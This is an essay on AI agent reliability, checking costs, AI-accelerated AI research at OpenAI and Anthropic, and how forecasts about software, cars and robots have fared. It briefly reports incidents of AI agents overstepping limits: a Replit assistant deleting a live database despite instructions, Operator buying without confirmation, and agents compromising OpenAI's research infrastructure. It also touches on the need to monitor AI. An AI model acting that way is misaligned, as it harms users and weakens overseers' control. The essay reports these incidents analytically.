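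An agent that succeeds on only 16.1% of projects can still save a client money. The average project in the index cost about $600. A client who tries an agent first, and hires a freelancer only if it fails, saves an average of about $97 per project (0.161 × $600), minus the cost of running the agent and checking its work. The client comes out ahead if the agent costs $20 and the result takes a few minutes to judge, but loses money if an expert has to spend two hours checking it at $60 an hour.

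### When one success in a hundred is enough

The value of an unreliable agent depends heavily on how easily and dependably somebody can check its work. An agent that solves a problem in only 1% of its tries is useless to anyone who must act on its first answer. But if a program can recognise a correct answer without fail, the agent can keep trying until the program finds one. The chance of at least one success in *n* independent tries is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which reaches 99% when *n* is ln 0.01 / ln 0.99, or about 460. At a 10% success rate, 44 tries are enough.

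Mathematicians have a checker of this kind. They can write a proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a program then verifies that each step follows from the previous ones. In November 2026, AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, and the proof exists in Lean. Kelly and colleagues cite it along with computer-checked progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. They contrast both with the coffee mugs, since models can reach results like these and still miscount the objects in a picture.

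The contrast is less strange given that pass@*k* is the right measure for mathematical proofs, since a system has to find a proof only once and earlier failed attempts don't matter. Once Lean has accepted a proof, the proof is reliable even if it came from an unreliable system. People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what they intended, but for a famous conjecture the statement is short and many experts can read it.

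More tries don't always help, because a model's tries aren't fully independent. In the table above, giving GPT-6.2 Astra four tries instead of one raises its success rate only from 97.8% to 97.9%. It has almost no chance on the questions it misses, so repeating them adds little. The figure of 460 tries applies only to problems on which the agent has a 1% chance each time.

Most checkers are also less dependable than Lean. Suppose a checker accepts every right answer and 1% of wrong ones, and the agent keeps trying until the checker accepts an answer.

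| Agent's success rate per try | Share of accepted answers that are right |
|---|---|
| 90% | 99.9% |
| 50% | 99% |
| 10% | 92% |
| 1% | 50% |

A less reliable agent needs a better checker. When an agent succeeds once in a hundred tries, 99% of accepted answers will be right only if the checker accepts no more than about one in 10,000 wrong answers. By the maintainers' standard, the tests in METR's study fell far short of this. A company that runs a coding agent until the tests pass may still need a programmer to read the code.

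### Mistakes that nobody can catch or undo

Programming is unusual in having quick automatic checks. Most of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed had none. The team whose agent handles insurance approvals may learn of a mistake only when a patient's treatment is delayed or somebody loses money.

People notice other mistakes immediately, but too late to stop them. Rabanser and colleagues describe how an AI assistant from Replit, a programming platform, deleted a company's live database despite instructions not to. OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, bought something without asking its user to confirm. Trying again doesn't undo such mistakes, so a high pass@*k* isn't enough for these tasks. The agent has to get them right every time, which requires the extra nines of reliability that Karpathy described.

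Engineers can sometimes set up a task so that an agent's mistakes do less harm. If an agent deletes a database, a company with a backup can restore it, and an agent that drafts emails for a person to send can't offend a customer by itself. The read-only agents and sandboxes of 2025 also limit the harm. These safeguards let a company use an agent years before it could safely work alone, so a forecast that assumes no economic effects until agents are fully dependable will put the first effects too late.

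When an agent is unreliable, people have to spend time checking its work. Suppose an agent drafts 1,000 emails a day and one of them contains a serious mistake. An employee who reads each draft for 20 seconds would need about five and a half hours a day to check them all. If the agent could flag 50 doubtful drafts that nearly always included the bad one, the reading would take about 17 minutes. To do that, the agent would have to distinguish its good work from its bad, an ability that had barely improved on the GAIA benchmark.

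## Whether AI can speed up AI research before it is dependable elsewhere

AI companies can check their own agents' work more easily than most customers can, so some forecasters reject premise 3 of the engineering argument, that the large effects they predict need dependable products. They reason roughly as follows:

1. An AI company can use its own agents as soon as they save its researchers time, even if they often fail.
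2. This speeds up research, so better agents arrive sooner.
3. The better agents do more of the research, which speeds it up again.
4. Capability can therefore rise a long way while outside customers are still waiting for an agent they can rely on.

In *AI 2027*, AI help makes a fictional company's algorithmic progress 50% faster in early 2026 and about 50 times faster by September 2027.

Forethought, a research organisation, has studied whether such a process would keep accelerating. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson consider a company whose AI does all the research but which gets no additional chips. The answer depends on a number *r*, which is how many times software efficiency doubles when total past research effort doubles. If each doubling of efficiency lets the same chips do twice as much research, the time between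 doublings changes like this:

1. The easiest ideas come first, so each doubling takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much effort as the one before.
2. The AI researchers now supply effort twice as fast.
3. The next doubling therefore takes 2^(1/*r*)/2 times as long.

If *r* is 1, every doubling takes the same time. If *r* is 1.2, each takes 11% less time than the last, and if *r* is 0.8, each takes 19% more. Forethought's estimates centre slightly above 1, with a wide range on both sides. Even at 1.2, progress speeds up slowly at first. If the first doubling took six months, ten doublings (a thousandfold gain) would take a little over three years, rather than the five years needed if *r* were 1.

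### What OpenAI and Anthropic measured

The companies have begun to publish figures on how much of their research AI does. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, estimates that when researchers gave agents tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the agents completed 46% of them unaided in October, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). Agents therefore completed the longer tasks more often in October than the shorter ones in March. Success also varied with the kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

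OpenAI had described its method for making such estimates in an earlier post, *Research acceleration* (September 2026). An AI agent judged whether each session had succeeded, and the human times were also estimates. OpenAI left out sessions whose outcome was uncertain, which could greatly inflate the reported success rate. If a third of all sessions were uncertain and all of those had failed, a reported rate of 46% would correspond to a true rate of 31%.

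The 46% covers only tasks that researchers chose to give agents, so it also isn't the share of OpenAI's research that agents can do. Very little of what agents produced was high-level planning. In the September data, more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

Anthropic's measure is closer to a share of all the work. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that the company's model Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. People supervised the work, and Anthropic's own models rated whether Claude had led it. Models may overlook the mistakes that similar models make, so both companies' figures need outside checks. A constant bias would distort the level more than the trend, but the rise is trustworthy only if the raters applied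 a sound definition of leading a piece of work.

Choosing the next step in research is harder to hand over to AI. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an internal test at difficult points in real research sessions. In that test, Claude matched the human researcher's judgement about the next step 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

The companies find their agents useful. OpenAI's median researcher used over $600 of AI a day in mid-August, at the prices customers pay, and $2,400 a day in October. That is two doublings in about two months, which fits Emberson's finding for Epoch AI in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. The heaviest users ran up as much as $23,000 a day, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026). Few other workplaces would pay this much for an assistant that fails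 so often. But the spending doesn't show how much faster the research goes.

### Why half the work isn't half the time

Suppose research takes 100 days, and AI makes half of that work ten times faster. The slow half still takes 50 days and the fast half takes five, so the whole takes 55 days and goes only 1.8 times as fast. In general, if AI speeds up a share *s* of the work by a factor *k*, the overall speed-up is

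1 / ((1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*)

Computer engineers know this formula as Amdahl's law.

| Share of the work AI speeds up | Overall speed-up if that share goes 10 times faster | If it goes 100 times faster | If it takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26% | 1.3 | 1.35 | 1.35 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

Most of the acceleration comes from automating the last few per cent of the work, which people still do because agents are bad at it. In its September post, OpenAI likewise expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of researchers' effort and become the important bottlenecks.

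The formula assumes that research always needs the same mixture of tasks. A reader commenting on a post by METR's Thomas Kwa applies the formula to code. If researchers spent half their time on other work and that work were a strict bottleneck, a company could only double its code output, even if writing code took no time. Anthropic reports that its code output per engineer has far more than doubled. Either the bottleneck isn't strict, because researchers have found ways to replace other work with code, or much of the additional code has little value.

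Faster researchers also still have to share the same computers, so AI progress speeds up less than their work does. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, offers a guess that overall AI progress would double if the labour in it went about five times faster. Under the timelines model of the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, the labour would have to go around eight times faster. Anthropic estimated that doubling progress would take roughly ten times the gain it had observed, or about 40-fold if that gain was fourfold.

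These figures lead to quite different forecasts. Suppose progress is proportional to labour speed raised to a fixed power. That power is 0.43 if a fivefold speed-up doubles progress, 0.33 if doubling takes an eightfold speed-up, and 0.19 if it takes a fortyfold one. Researchers working ten times faster would then make progress 2.7, 2.2 or 1.5 times as fast. The Redwood analysis is very sceptical of the last figure, but under all three estimates a large gain in productivity produces a much smaller gain in progress.

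### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

The best outside evidence on overall speed comes from METR. In May it criticised Anthropic for relying on a small survey of its own staff. METR (2026) considered such surveys weak evidence and objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it. From August to October, METR's staff worked at Anthropic, interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data.

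METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the main measurement, an index combining many benchmarks, has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). When METR included other developers' models, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR guesses that AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

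Taken literally, that guess means the use of AI alone would have made progress about 1.8 times as fast. By the formula above, AI would have to save at least 44% of the working time. Claude led only 26% of the work in August, but the two figures can be consistent if Claude also speeds up the work that people lead.

But the pace of AI progress can change for other reasons. Epoch AI found that its own index of capabilities began to grow 90% faster in April 2024, around the time companies learned to train reasoning models. METR's baseline starts in March 2024 and includes almost all of that faster period, so the recent doubling is a further acceleration. Still, the 2024 change shows that one new training method can nearly double the pace without AI doing much of the research. METR also thinks causes other than AI probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025.

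Readers can't check most of METR's reasoning because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. In a public report in August, Anthropic had said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says that the private version of that report had a central estimate just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. So Anthropic and METR largely agree on the size of the speedup.

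The finding supports steps 1 and 2 of the research-automation argument, since agents that fail at half of their longer tasks already seem to speed up research. It is weaker evidence for step 3, because one doubling doesn't show that another will follow. Still, Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. Lorica adds that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), the blogger called thezvi above, is less cautious. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, he says a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors, less than a year away.

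### Experiments need computers

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, says computing power is still "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. He also says that better algorithms account for most of the growth in capabilities in recent years, and that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training, less than outsiders usually assumed. This gives some support to each side, because better ideas can produce large gains from a moderate training run, but researchers need many experiments to find them.

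Suppose a company has 10,000 chips for research, and a serious experiment uses 1,000 of them for a week. The company can run ten such experiments a week, whether it has a hundred human researchers or a million AI ones. The AI researchers could find bugs before an experiment starts, stop hopeless runs early and choose better ideas to test. If half of the experiments are wasted, avoiding all the waste would double the rate of useful ones. To go any faster after that, the company would need more chips or a way to learn the same things from smaller experiments.

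In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), the economists Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how well labour can replace computing power, using data on leading AI companies from 2014 to 2024. In one version of their model, researchers could replace computing power fairly easily. In another, in which experiments had to grow along with the largest models, they could hardly replace it at all. Because the data cover so few companies, the result depends more on the choice of model than on the data.

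A related problem is that some ideas help mainly in large training runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, describes a hypothetical method that makes a small run 1.1 times as efficient but makes a run with 100,000 times as much computing power four times as efficient. Some past software progress may therefore have depended on a growing supply of chips, in which case progress would slow if the supply stopped growing. Davidson accepts this but thinks the effect is small, because companies probably measure algorithmic progress every few months and computing power doesn't grow much in that time. He is guessing about the companies' methods, and he asks them to publish the data that would settle the question.

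Dean and Larsen, who helped write *AI 2027*, also treat computing power as essential. Their paper *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026) proposes slowing AI down by moving chips away from capabilities research, cutting its share of a company's computing power from 66% to 20% in their example. That would achieve little if AI researchers could easily do without the chips. So the dispute is over how much faster research can go with a given supply of computing power, and METR's result suggests that the limit is at least some way above the pace of 2025.

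### How dependable research code has to be

Part of AI research has a good automatic check. In pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, the model learns to predict text, and a number called the loss measures how well it does this. An agent could propose ten changes to the training method, nine of them useless, and usually find the good one by comparing the losses. But Davidson's point about scale applies here. A cheap test on a small model may miss an idea that would work in a large one, and testing on a large model costs far more.

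The loss also doesn't measure the second stage, reinforcement learning, which among other things trains a model to be honest and useful. No score will reveal every mistake in an experiment. If an agent accidentally lets test questions into the training data, the method it is testing will look better than it is, and the team may spend months building on a false result. OpenAI notes that a failure at any step can hold up the whole process.

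Unreliable agents have already delayed research at OpenAI. On 20 July 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, the company shut down a service it used for training and brought it back with tighter restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects progress to be "increasingly" limited by how well people can monitor AI (Kahn 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*).

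Two weeks is about 4% of a year, so a company whose agents doubled its speed could have several such pauses and still get far more done than it would without agents. AI research can evidently tolerate much more failure than a driverless taxi service. But that tolerance shrinks as people leave the process. A company that relies on experts to catch mistakes can't hand their work to agents unless the agents can catch one another's mistakes. The first doubling of speed needed much less dependability than a tenfold increase would, because a tenfold increase requires AI to take over at least 90% of the work.

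### Does faster research transform the economy?

In *Most AI Value Will Come From Broad Automation, Not From R&D* (2025), Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett object to the focus on research. They wrote it for Epoch AI before co-founding Mechanize, a company that aims to automate ordinary work. They argue that research has accounted for only a modest part of the growth in output per worker, and that much of the rest came from giving workers more and better equipment. They also think that a system that could do everything a researcher does would need such a wide range of abilities that AI would already have automated many easier jobs.

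If they are right, premise 3 still holds in most of the economy, because automating millions of ordinary jobs requires products that employers can depend on. But past growth is a limited guide, because it shows what research contributed at its historical pace, and the forecasters they are answering expect research to go many times faster.

A LessWrong essay, *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else*, predicts the opposite order. It argues that AI companies are all trying to automate AI research and care about other jobs mainly as a source of money. They are therefore automating research about as fast as they can, while agents may be poor at other jobs partly because nobody has tried very hard to improve them. Once research is automated, the companies could turn to those jobs and quickly make agents better at them.

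The essay understates how much AI research depends on money. Chips are expensive, and companies pay for them with revenue from customers or with investment that anticipates such revenue. If products stay too unreliable to sell widely, the companies will eventually have to buy fewer chips, and their research will slow. But the products only have to be good enough that customers will pay for them, and customers already buy agents that need supervision.

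### What faster research could do for robots

An automated AI researcher could reduce the robot data gap by designing models that learn a chore from fewer demonstrations, improving the simulation of hands and objects, or working out what went wrong in thousands of failed attempts. But someone would still have to measure how real cloth slips and stretches before a simulator could reproduce it.

Science in general has the same mixture of desk work and physical work. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analysed over half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. Reading and writing accounted for more than half of the average scientist's messages. Nearly all the scientists who answered a survey expected AI to speed up discovery in their fields, but Liao and colleagues warn that gains in some tasks may do little for science as a whole if other essential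 tasks remain bottlenecks.

For a robot, the hardest of these to speed up is testing. Confirming each further nine of reliability takes ten times as many trials, so testing takes up a growing share of the schedule. Suppose each nine takes 40 weeks of engineering, and a company's robots can do 150 trials a week. The table shows what happens if AI makes the engineering ten times faster but doesn't speed up the trials.

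| Failure rate to confirm | Trials without a failure | Weeks now | Weeks with faster engineering | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1% | 300 | 42 | 6 | 7 times |
| Below 0.1% | 3,000 | 60 | 24 | 2.5 times |
| Below 0.01% | 30,000 | 240 | 204 | 1.2 times |

With these invented numbers, automated research would produce a series of impressive new robots but help less and less with making them dependable. The company could avoid this slowdown by building more robots, since 100 times as many would finish the last set of trials in two weeks. It could also sell the robot for work where a 1% failure rate is acceptable and use those paid jobs as trials, as Waymo now collects miles from paying customers.

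More robots wouldn't help with every test. To learn whether a gripper still works after a year of dust and heat, engineers can wear it out sooner by running it harder than normal, but to check that this shortcut is accurate they need a gripper that has been in use for a year. A household robot has to be safe around children who behave in ways its designers didn't think of. An AI researcher could suggest many of those behaviors in an afternoon, but the company would still have to put robots into homes to find the rest.

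## How forecasts on each side have fared

Both sides have made forecasts whose dates have passed. Since 2024, forecasters who expected rapid progress have done well on software, although many still underestimated the pace. The engineers have done better on cars and robots, but their record is less impressive than it looks.

### Brooks's predictions of 2018

On 1 January 2018, Brooks published dated predictions about cars, robots, AI and spaceflight, and promised to review them every year until 2050. Most say that something will happen "no earlier than" a certain year. A few give a year by which it will happen, and others say "not in my lifetime", which he defines as not before 2050. Here are seven of them:

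| Prediction | Brooks's date | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | No earlier than 2028 | Waymo operates in 13 to 15 areas |
| A driverless taxi that stops anywhere passengers like within part of a major US city | No earlier than 2032 | Arguably here already |
| A major city keeps human drivers out of a sizeable area | No earlier than 2027, by 2031 | No city has done it |
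| A robot that can get around almost any US home | Lab demonstration no earlier than 2026, expensive product 2030, affordable product 2035 | Brooks had seen no lab demonstration by the summer |
| Dexterous robot hands that anyone can buy | No earlier than 2030, by 2040 | Not yet |
| A robot that helps elderly people wash, get out of bed and so on | No earlier than 2028 | No dependable demonstration of even one such task, according to Brooks |
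| A "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning | No earlier than 2023, by 2027 | Brooks counts language models |

In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) says his predictions have held up pretty well, though he was a little too optimistic overall. He finds that optimism ironic because he thinks many readers in 2018 considered him very pessimistic.

He grades his own predictions, and most of them are hard to get wrong. Of the 18 about cars, 14 give only an earliest date, three say "not in my lifetime", and one gives a latest date. The other 17 can be wrong only if something happens too soon, so someone who believed that none of these things would ever happen could have made the same predictions.

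Brooks says his product dates for the home robot are "in real danger" because nobody has shown the ability in a lab. A robot that arrives late wouldn't contradict "no earlier than 2030", so he must also mean the date as a rough estimate. Read that way, his dates have been too optimistic about robots.

But an earliest date is informative if other people expect the event sooner. In 2018, several car companies promised driverless taxis within a few years, and Brooks was right to contradict them.

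In the summer of 2026, Brooks scored seven predictions before their dates had arrived, including the one about 50 cities. Waymo had served five cities in 2025, and Brooks expected ten in 2026 but saw no way for it to grow fivefold to 50 in 2027. By November 2026 it was in 13 to 15 areas. If it grows by the same factor in 2027 as it did in 2026, it would reach between 34 and 45, so Brooks will probably be right, but by a much smaller margin than he assumed.

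Brooks also relaxed the test to count taxis with remote helpers, a generous change that makes the prediction easier to disprove. If he applied the same rule to the rest of the list, though, his 2032 prediction would be in doubt, because Waymo's passengers in San Francisco already choose where to go within a large area. He can reply that the stops still aren't arbitrary, since a Waymo would not take him to his own house that summer, even after he spent over 20 minutes on the phone with customer support. Most riders would probably still say that the service has arrived, about six years before his earliest date.

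His score on language models is also doubtful. He admits he had no idea they would be the next big thing and says he was lucky with the year. But his prediction was about something "beyond deep learning", and language models are deep neural networks. Read literally, the prediction hasn't come true, though it has a year left.

A list of predictions also leaves out whatever its author didn't think to predict. Brooks says the growth of SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket surprised him. It had flown 46 times by the start of 2018 and 582 times by the start of 2026, an increase of about 38% a year. So use of a complex physical machine can grow much faster than an experienced engineer expects.

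Brooks's newer predictions, which run to the end of 2035, will be harder to score. For example, he predicts that the dexterity of robots in actual use "will remain pathetic compared to human hands". Without an agreed test, he and a robot company could both claim in 2035 to have been right about the same machine.

### Promises of driverless cars

Brooks's caution looks best beside what companies were promising.

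| Who and when | Promise | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Sergey Brin of Google, September 2012 | Ordinary people will be able to use self-driving cars within five years | Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in 2020 |
| Ford, August 2016 | Cars without steering wheels in a taxi service in 2021 | Ford never launched one |
| Elon Musk of Tesla, October 2016 | A Tesla will drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017 | Tesla missed the date |
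| General Motors, November 2017 | Driverless taxis in big cities in 2019 | Cruise began charging for driverless rides in 2022 and closed its service after the 2023 accident |
| Musk, April 2019 | More than a million Tesla robotaxis on the road in 2020 | None in 2020 |
| Musk, July 2025 | Robotaxis for about half the US population by the end of 2025, if regulators agree | Service in two areas, with Tesla staff in the cars |

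In the summer of 2026, Brooks wrote that Tesla's supposedly driverless taxis still had people sitting in them or following in a chase car.

The companies that made these promises stood to gain from them. Tesla has sold "Full Self-Driving" software since 2016, and Ford and General Motors wanted investors to see them as technology companies. The promises are also famous because they failed, so the table isn't a fair sample of what people in the industry believed.

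The two companies that did launch a service needed 1.6 and 2.2 times as long as they had forecast. Brin allowed five years for a launch that took eight, and General Motors allowed about two years for one that took four and a half. No such multiplier works for Ford, which gave up, or for Musk's million robotaxis, so doubling every company's estimate would have produced reasonably good forecasts for the two successes and bad ones for the rest.

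### Forecasts about software

Forecasts about software have mostly underestimated progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts, including his own. He found that the general public and superforecasters (people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events) expected far too little progress. AI experts did better but still expected too little. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and he suggests reading their "six months" as six to 18 months. That multiplier of one to three is close to the figures for Google and General Motors.

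Around the start of 2025, a project called the AI Digest asked 421 people for predictions about that year. In a separate review, Epoch AI compared the median answers with the results. The table combines figures from both reviews. FrontierMath is a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, OSWorld consists of simple tasks on a computer, and Cybench uses problems from professional hacking competitions. Revenue is annualised, meaning a recent month's sales multiplied by 12.

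| What people forecast | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2025 (AI Digest median) | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified, end of 2025 (AI Digest median) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld, end of 2025 (AI Digest median) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, end of 2025 (AI Digest median) | 62% | 82% |
| Revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 (AI Digest median) | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
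| FrontierMath, end of 2026 (Todd) | 32% | 94% by September |
| Revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $90 billion | $100 billion by July |

The accuracy of the two FrontierMath forecasts depended on who made them. The AI Digest group predicted 40% for the end of 2025 and was almost exactly right. Later that year Todd, who was more bullish than most of his fellow forecasters, predicted only 32% for the end of 2026, a score that models passed within months. So "almost everyone" is too strong, at least for benchmarks. But the AI Digest group was unusual. Half of its members expected machines to outdo human workers at every task by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that this would end extremely badly.

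Todd gives two reasons for his errors. He assumed that AI progress, which had sped up in 2024, would slow partway back to the old trend, but it didn't. He also thought in percentage points, although going from 2% to 4% is about as big a step as going from 10% to 20%.

The largest errors concerned mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median guess was that AI would solve a problem like the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. The Riemann hypothesis, another Millennium Prize problem, followed in November. Todd had put the chance of such a result by the end of 2027 at 7%. He had expected a wider gap between answering hard questions with known answers and having new ideas.

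Mathematics is also where unreliability matters least, because a proof only has to succeed once. Revenue is therefore better evidence against the engineers, since customers rarely keep paying for something that doesn't help them. According to Epoch AI, its forecasters had started from an outdated revenue figure, but even from the right one, the growth many of them assumed would have given at most about $19 billion. Actual revenue grew 4.8-fold in a year.

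Epoch AI quotes Patel's remark that models become impressive as fast as the optimists predict and useful as slowly as the pessimists predict. The revenue figures suggest that models have become useful faster than the pessimists predicted. But $100 billion in revenue is about a third of one per cent of America's annual output, so AI companies can beat sales forecasts while the economy hardly changes. Todd, like most forecasters, expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and there haven't been any. These reviews cover almost nothing physical, so they can't show that the optimists would have done as well on robots.

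*AI 2027*, the scenario in which AI takes over AI research, was more aggressive than nearly all of these forecasts. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who both worked on it, estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later raised this to about 75%. At 75%, a year in the scenario takes 16 months in reality. But the scenario underestimated revenue. It projected annual revenue of $38 billion for the largest AI company in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion.

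Its makers have since changed their dates again. Kokotajlo had been the most bullish, giving even odds of a "superhuman AI researcher" before 2029. After METR's report on Anthropic, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) said that all of them now think one will probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow development. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, and also lists many sceptics. These revisions are a sensible response to new evidence, but it is too early to know whether the new dates are right.

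### Karpathy's decade, two months later

In October 2025, Karpathy expected a "decade of agents", at the end of which they would work like hired employees.

By early 2026 Karpathy had changed his mind about coding agents. In a post that Willison (2026) reproduces, he wrote that, with "a number of asterisks", they "basically didn’t work before December" and basically work since. The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes mostly in English* quotes him as saying that agents had crossed "some kind of threshold of coherence".

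Karpathy repeated the claim in interviews. Fortune (2026) reports that on the podcast No Priors in March, he described December as a tipping point and said he was nervous about not being at the forefront. In a transcript of that conversation, *Andrej Karpathy on Code Agents, AutoResearch, and the Loopy Era of AI*, the host suggests that the user has become the limiting factor, and Karpathy agrees that it's "a skill issue". In *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, Dubach quotes another interview, in which Karpathy said he couldn't remember the last time he had corrected the agent and that he trusted it more and more until he was "vibe coding".

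In October he had exempted this kind of programming from his argument, because mistakes in it do little harm. His later remarks therefore don't show that agents can write production code without an expert to check it. They also don't settle when an agent will work like an employee, since that decade runs until 2035. The podcast host Rob Wiblin describes the change as a complete reversal, but thinks models still struggle with complex real-world tasks.

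The episode does give a reason to trust the method behind the forecast less. Karpathy based his ten-year forecast on intuition, and within about two months his intuitions about the kind of work he knows best had proved wrong. A forecaster should now give less weight to similar intuitions about software, including those of other engineers. Karpathy's estimate for self-driving is better supported, because it came from years of work on a particular product.

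Gradual changes in the models can cause a sudden change in usefulness. Suppose a programming job takes an hour by hand. With an agent, the programmer spends 20 minutes on instructions and checking, and each failure takes two more hours to untangle and redo.

- If the agent succeeds 60% of the time, the average job takes 20 + 0.4 × 120 = 68 minutes, so the agent wastes eight minutes.
- If it succeeds 80% of the time, the average job takes 20 + 0.2 × 120 = 44 minutes, so the agent saves 16.

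The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a programmer could dismiss agents in October and depend on them by January even though the models improved steadily. A company that tries an agent, rejects it and waits three years to try again could miss such a change.

### What experts say when asked in different ways

In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the forecast date for the full automation of labour was 69 years later than the one for high-level machine intelligence. This gap could look like an estimate of how long adoption takes.

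AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) asked when it would be feasible to automate every task and when it would be feasible to automate every occupation. Both questions told people to ignore adoption. Since an occupation is made up of tasks, machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, so the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks. Respondents still put it later, probably because of how people picture tasks and jobs. "Every occupation" may bring to mind a surgeon or a nursery teacher, while "every task" sounds more like a list of separate chores.

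AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* pools the answers to both questions and estimates a 20% chance that full automation will be feasible by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. This 55-year range summarizes the surveyed researchers' beliefs more fairly than either median.

Survey answers also change quickly. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the median date moved 13 years earlier for high-level machine intelligence and 48 years earlier for full automation. AI Impacts titled its report on the 2024 survey *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*. If a group keeps moving its dates earlier, its current date is probably still too late.

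The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel of computer scientists, economists and other experts. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), most of their forecasts fall far short of what the leaders of AI companies predict. The experts also estimated what share of the panel would say in 2030 that a scenario of "rapid" AI progress fitted best, and the result was 23%. A comment on the institute's *Introducing LEAP* explains that the institute reworded this result after criticism, as it had looked like a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030. The estimate doesn't give that probability, because an expert who is certain that 23% of the panel will choose the rapid scenario gives the same answer as one who sees a 23% chance that everybody will.

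Some surveys separate forecasts of AI's abilities from forecasts of its economic effects. In one published in March 2026, economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, accurate forecasters and members of the public answered the same questions. The median respondent in every group expected substantial advances in AI by 2030 but economic growth of only 2.5% a year.

### One job, four dates

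A bookkeeper takes about eight hours to do a small company's monthly accounts. The question of when AI will do this job has at least four answers, and the evidence on agents and adoption gives a rough date for each.

1. **Ability shown.** Recent agents can finish some tasks that take a person a working week, or 40 hours. One of them could very probably do a tidy set of accounts at least once, so this date is 2026.
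2. **Dependable product.** Suppose customers want 99% success. On Ord's model, the agent then needs a 50% horizon 69 times as long as the job, or 552 hours. If horizons on ordinary work are 33 times shorter than on METR's tasks, as Naam's comparison suggests, the METR horizon has to reach about 18,000 hours. Getting there from 40 hours takes 8.8 doublings, which is 35 months at the recent pace and 62 at the long-run pace.
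3. **Wide use.** Say this means half of all small companies. The faster case allows four years, about the time AI took to go from the release of ChatGPT to a billion users. The slower case allows 13, the longest that Linux took where buyers were choosing new machines anyway.
4. **Economic effect.** American factories made their big gains in the decade after electricity passed half of their power supply. Allow two more years in the faster case, and five in the slower one, for a rise in output per worker to show up in the statistics.

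| Event | Faster case | Slower case |
|---|---|---|
| Ability shown | 2026 | 2026 |
| Dependable product | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| Wide use | Late 2033 | Early 2045 |
| Economic effect | Late 2035 | Early 2050 |

A horizon of 18,000 hours is about nine years of full-time work. Nobody can test an agent on tasks anywhere near that long, so the dates for a dependable product are extrapolations. METR's logistic curve would put them 10 to 17 months later. The slower case assumes no overlap between engineering and adoption, so it is probably too slow.

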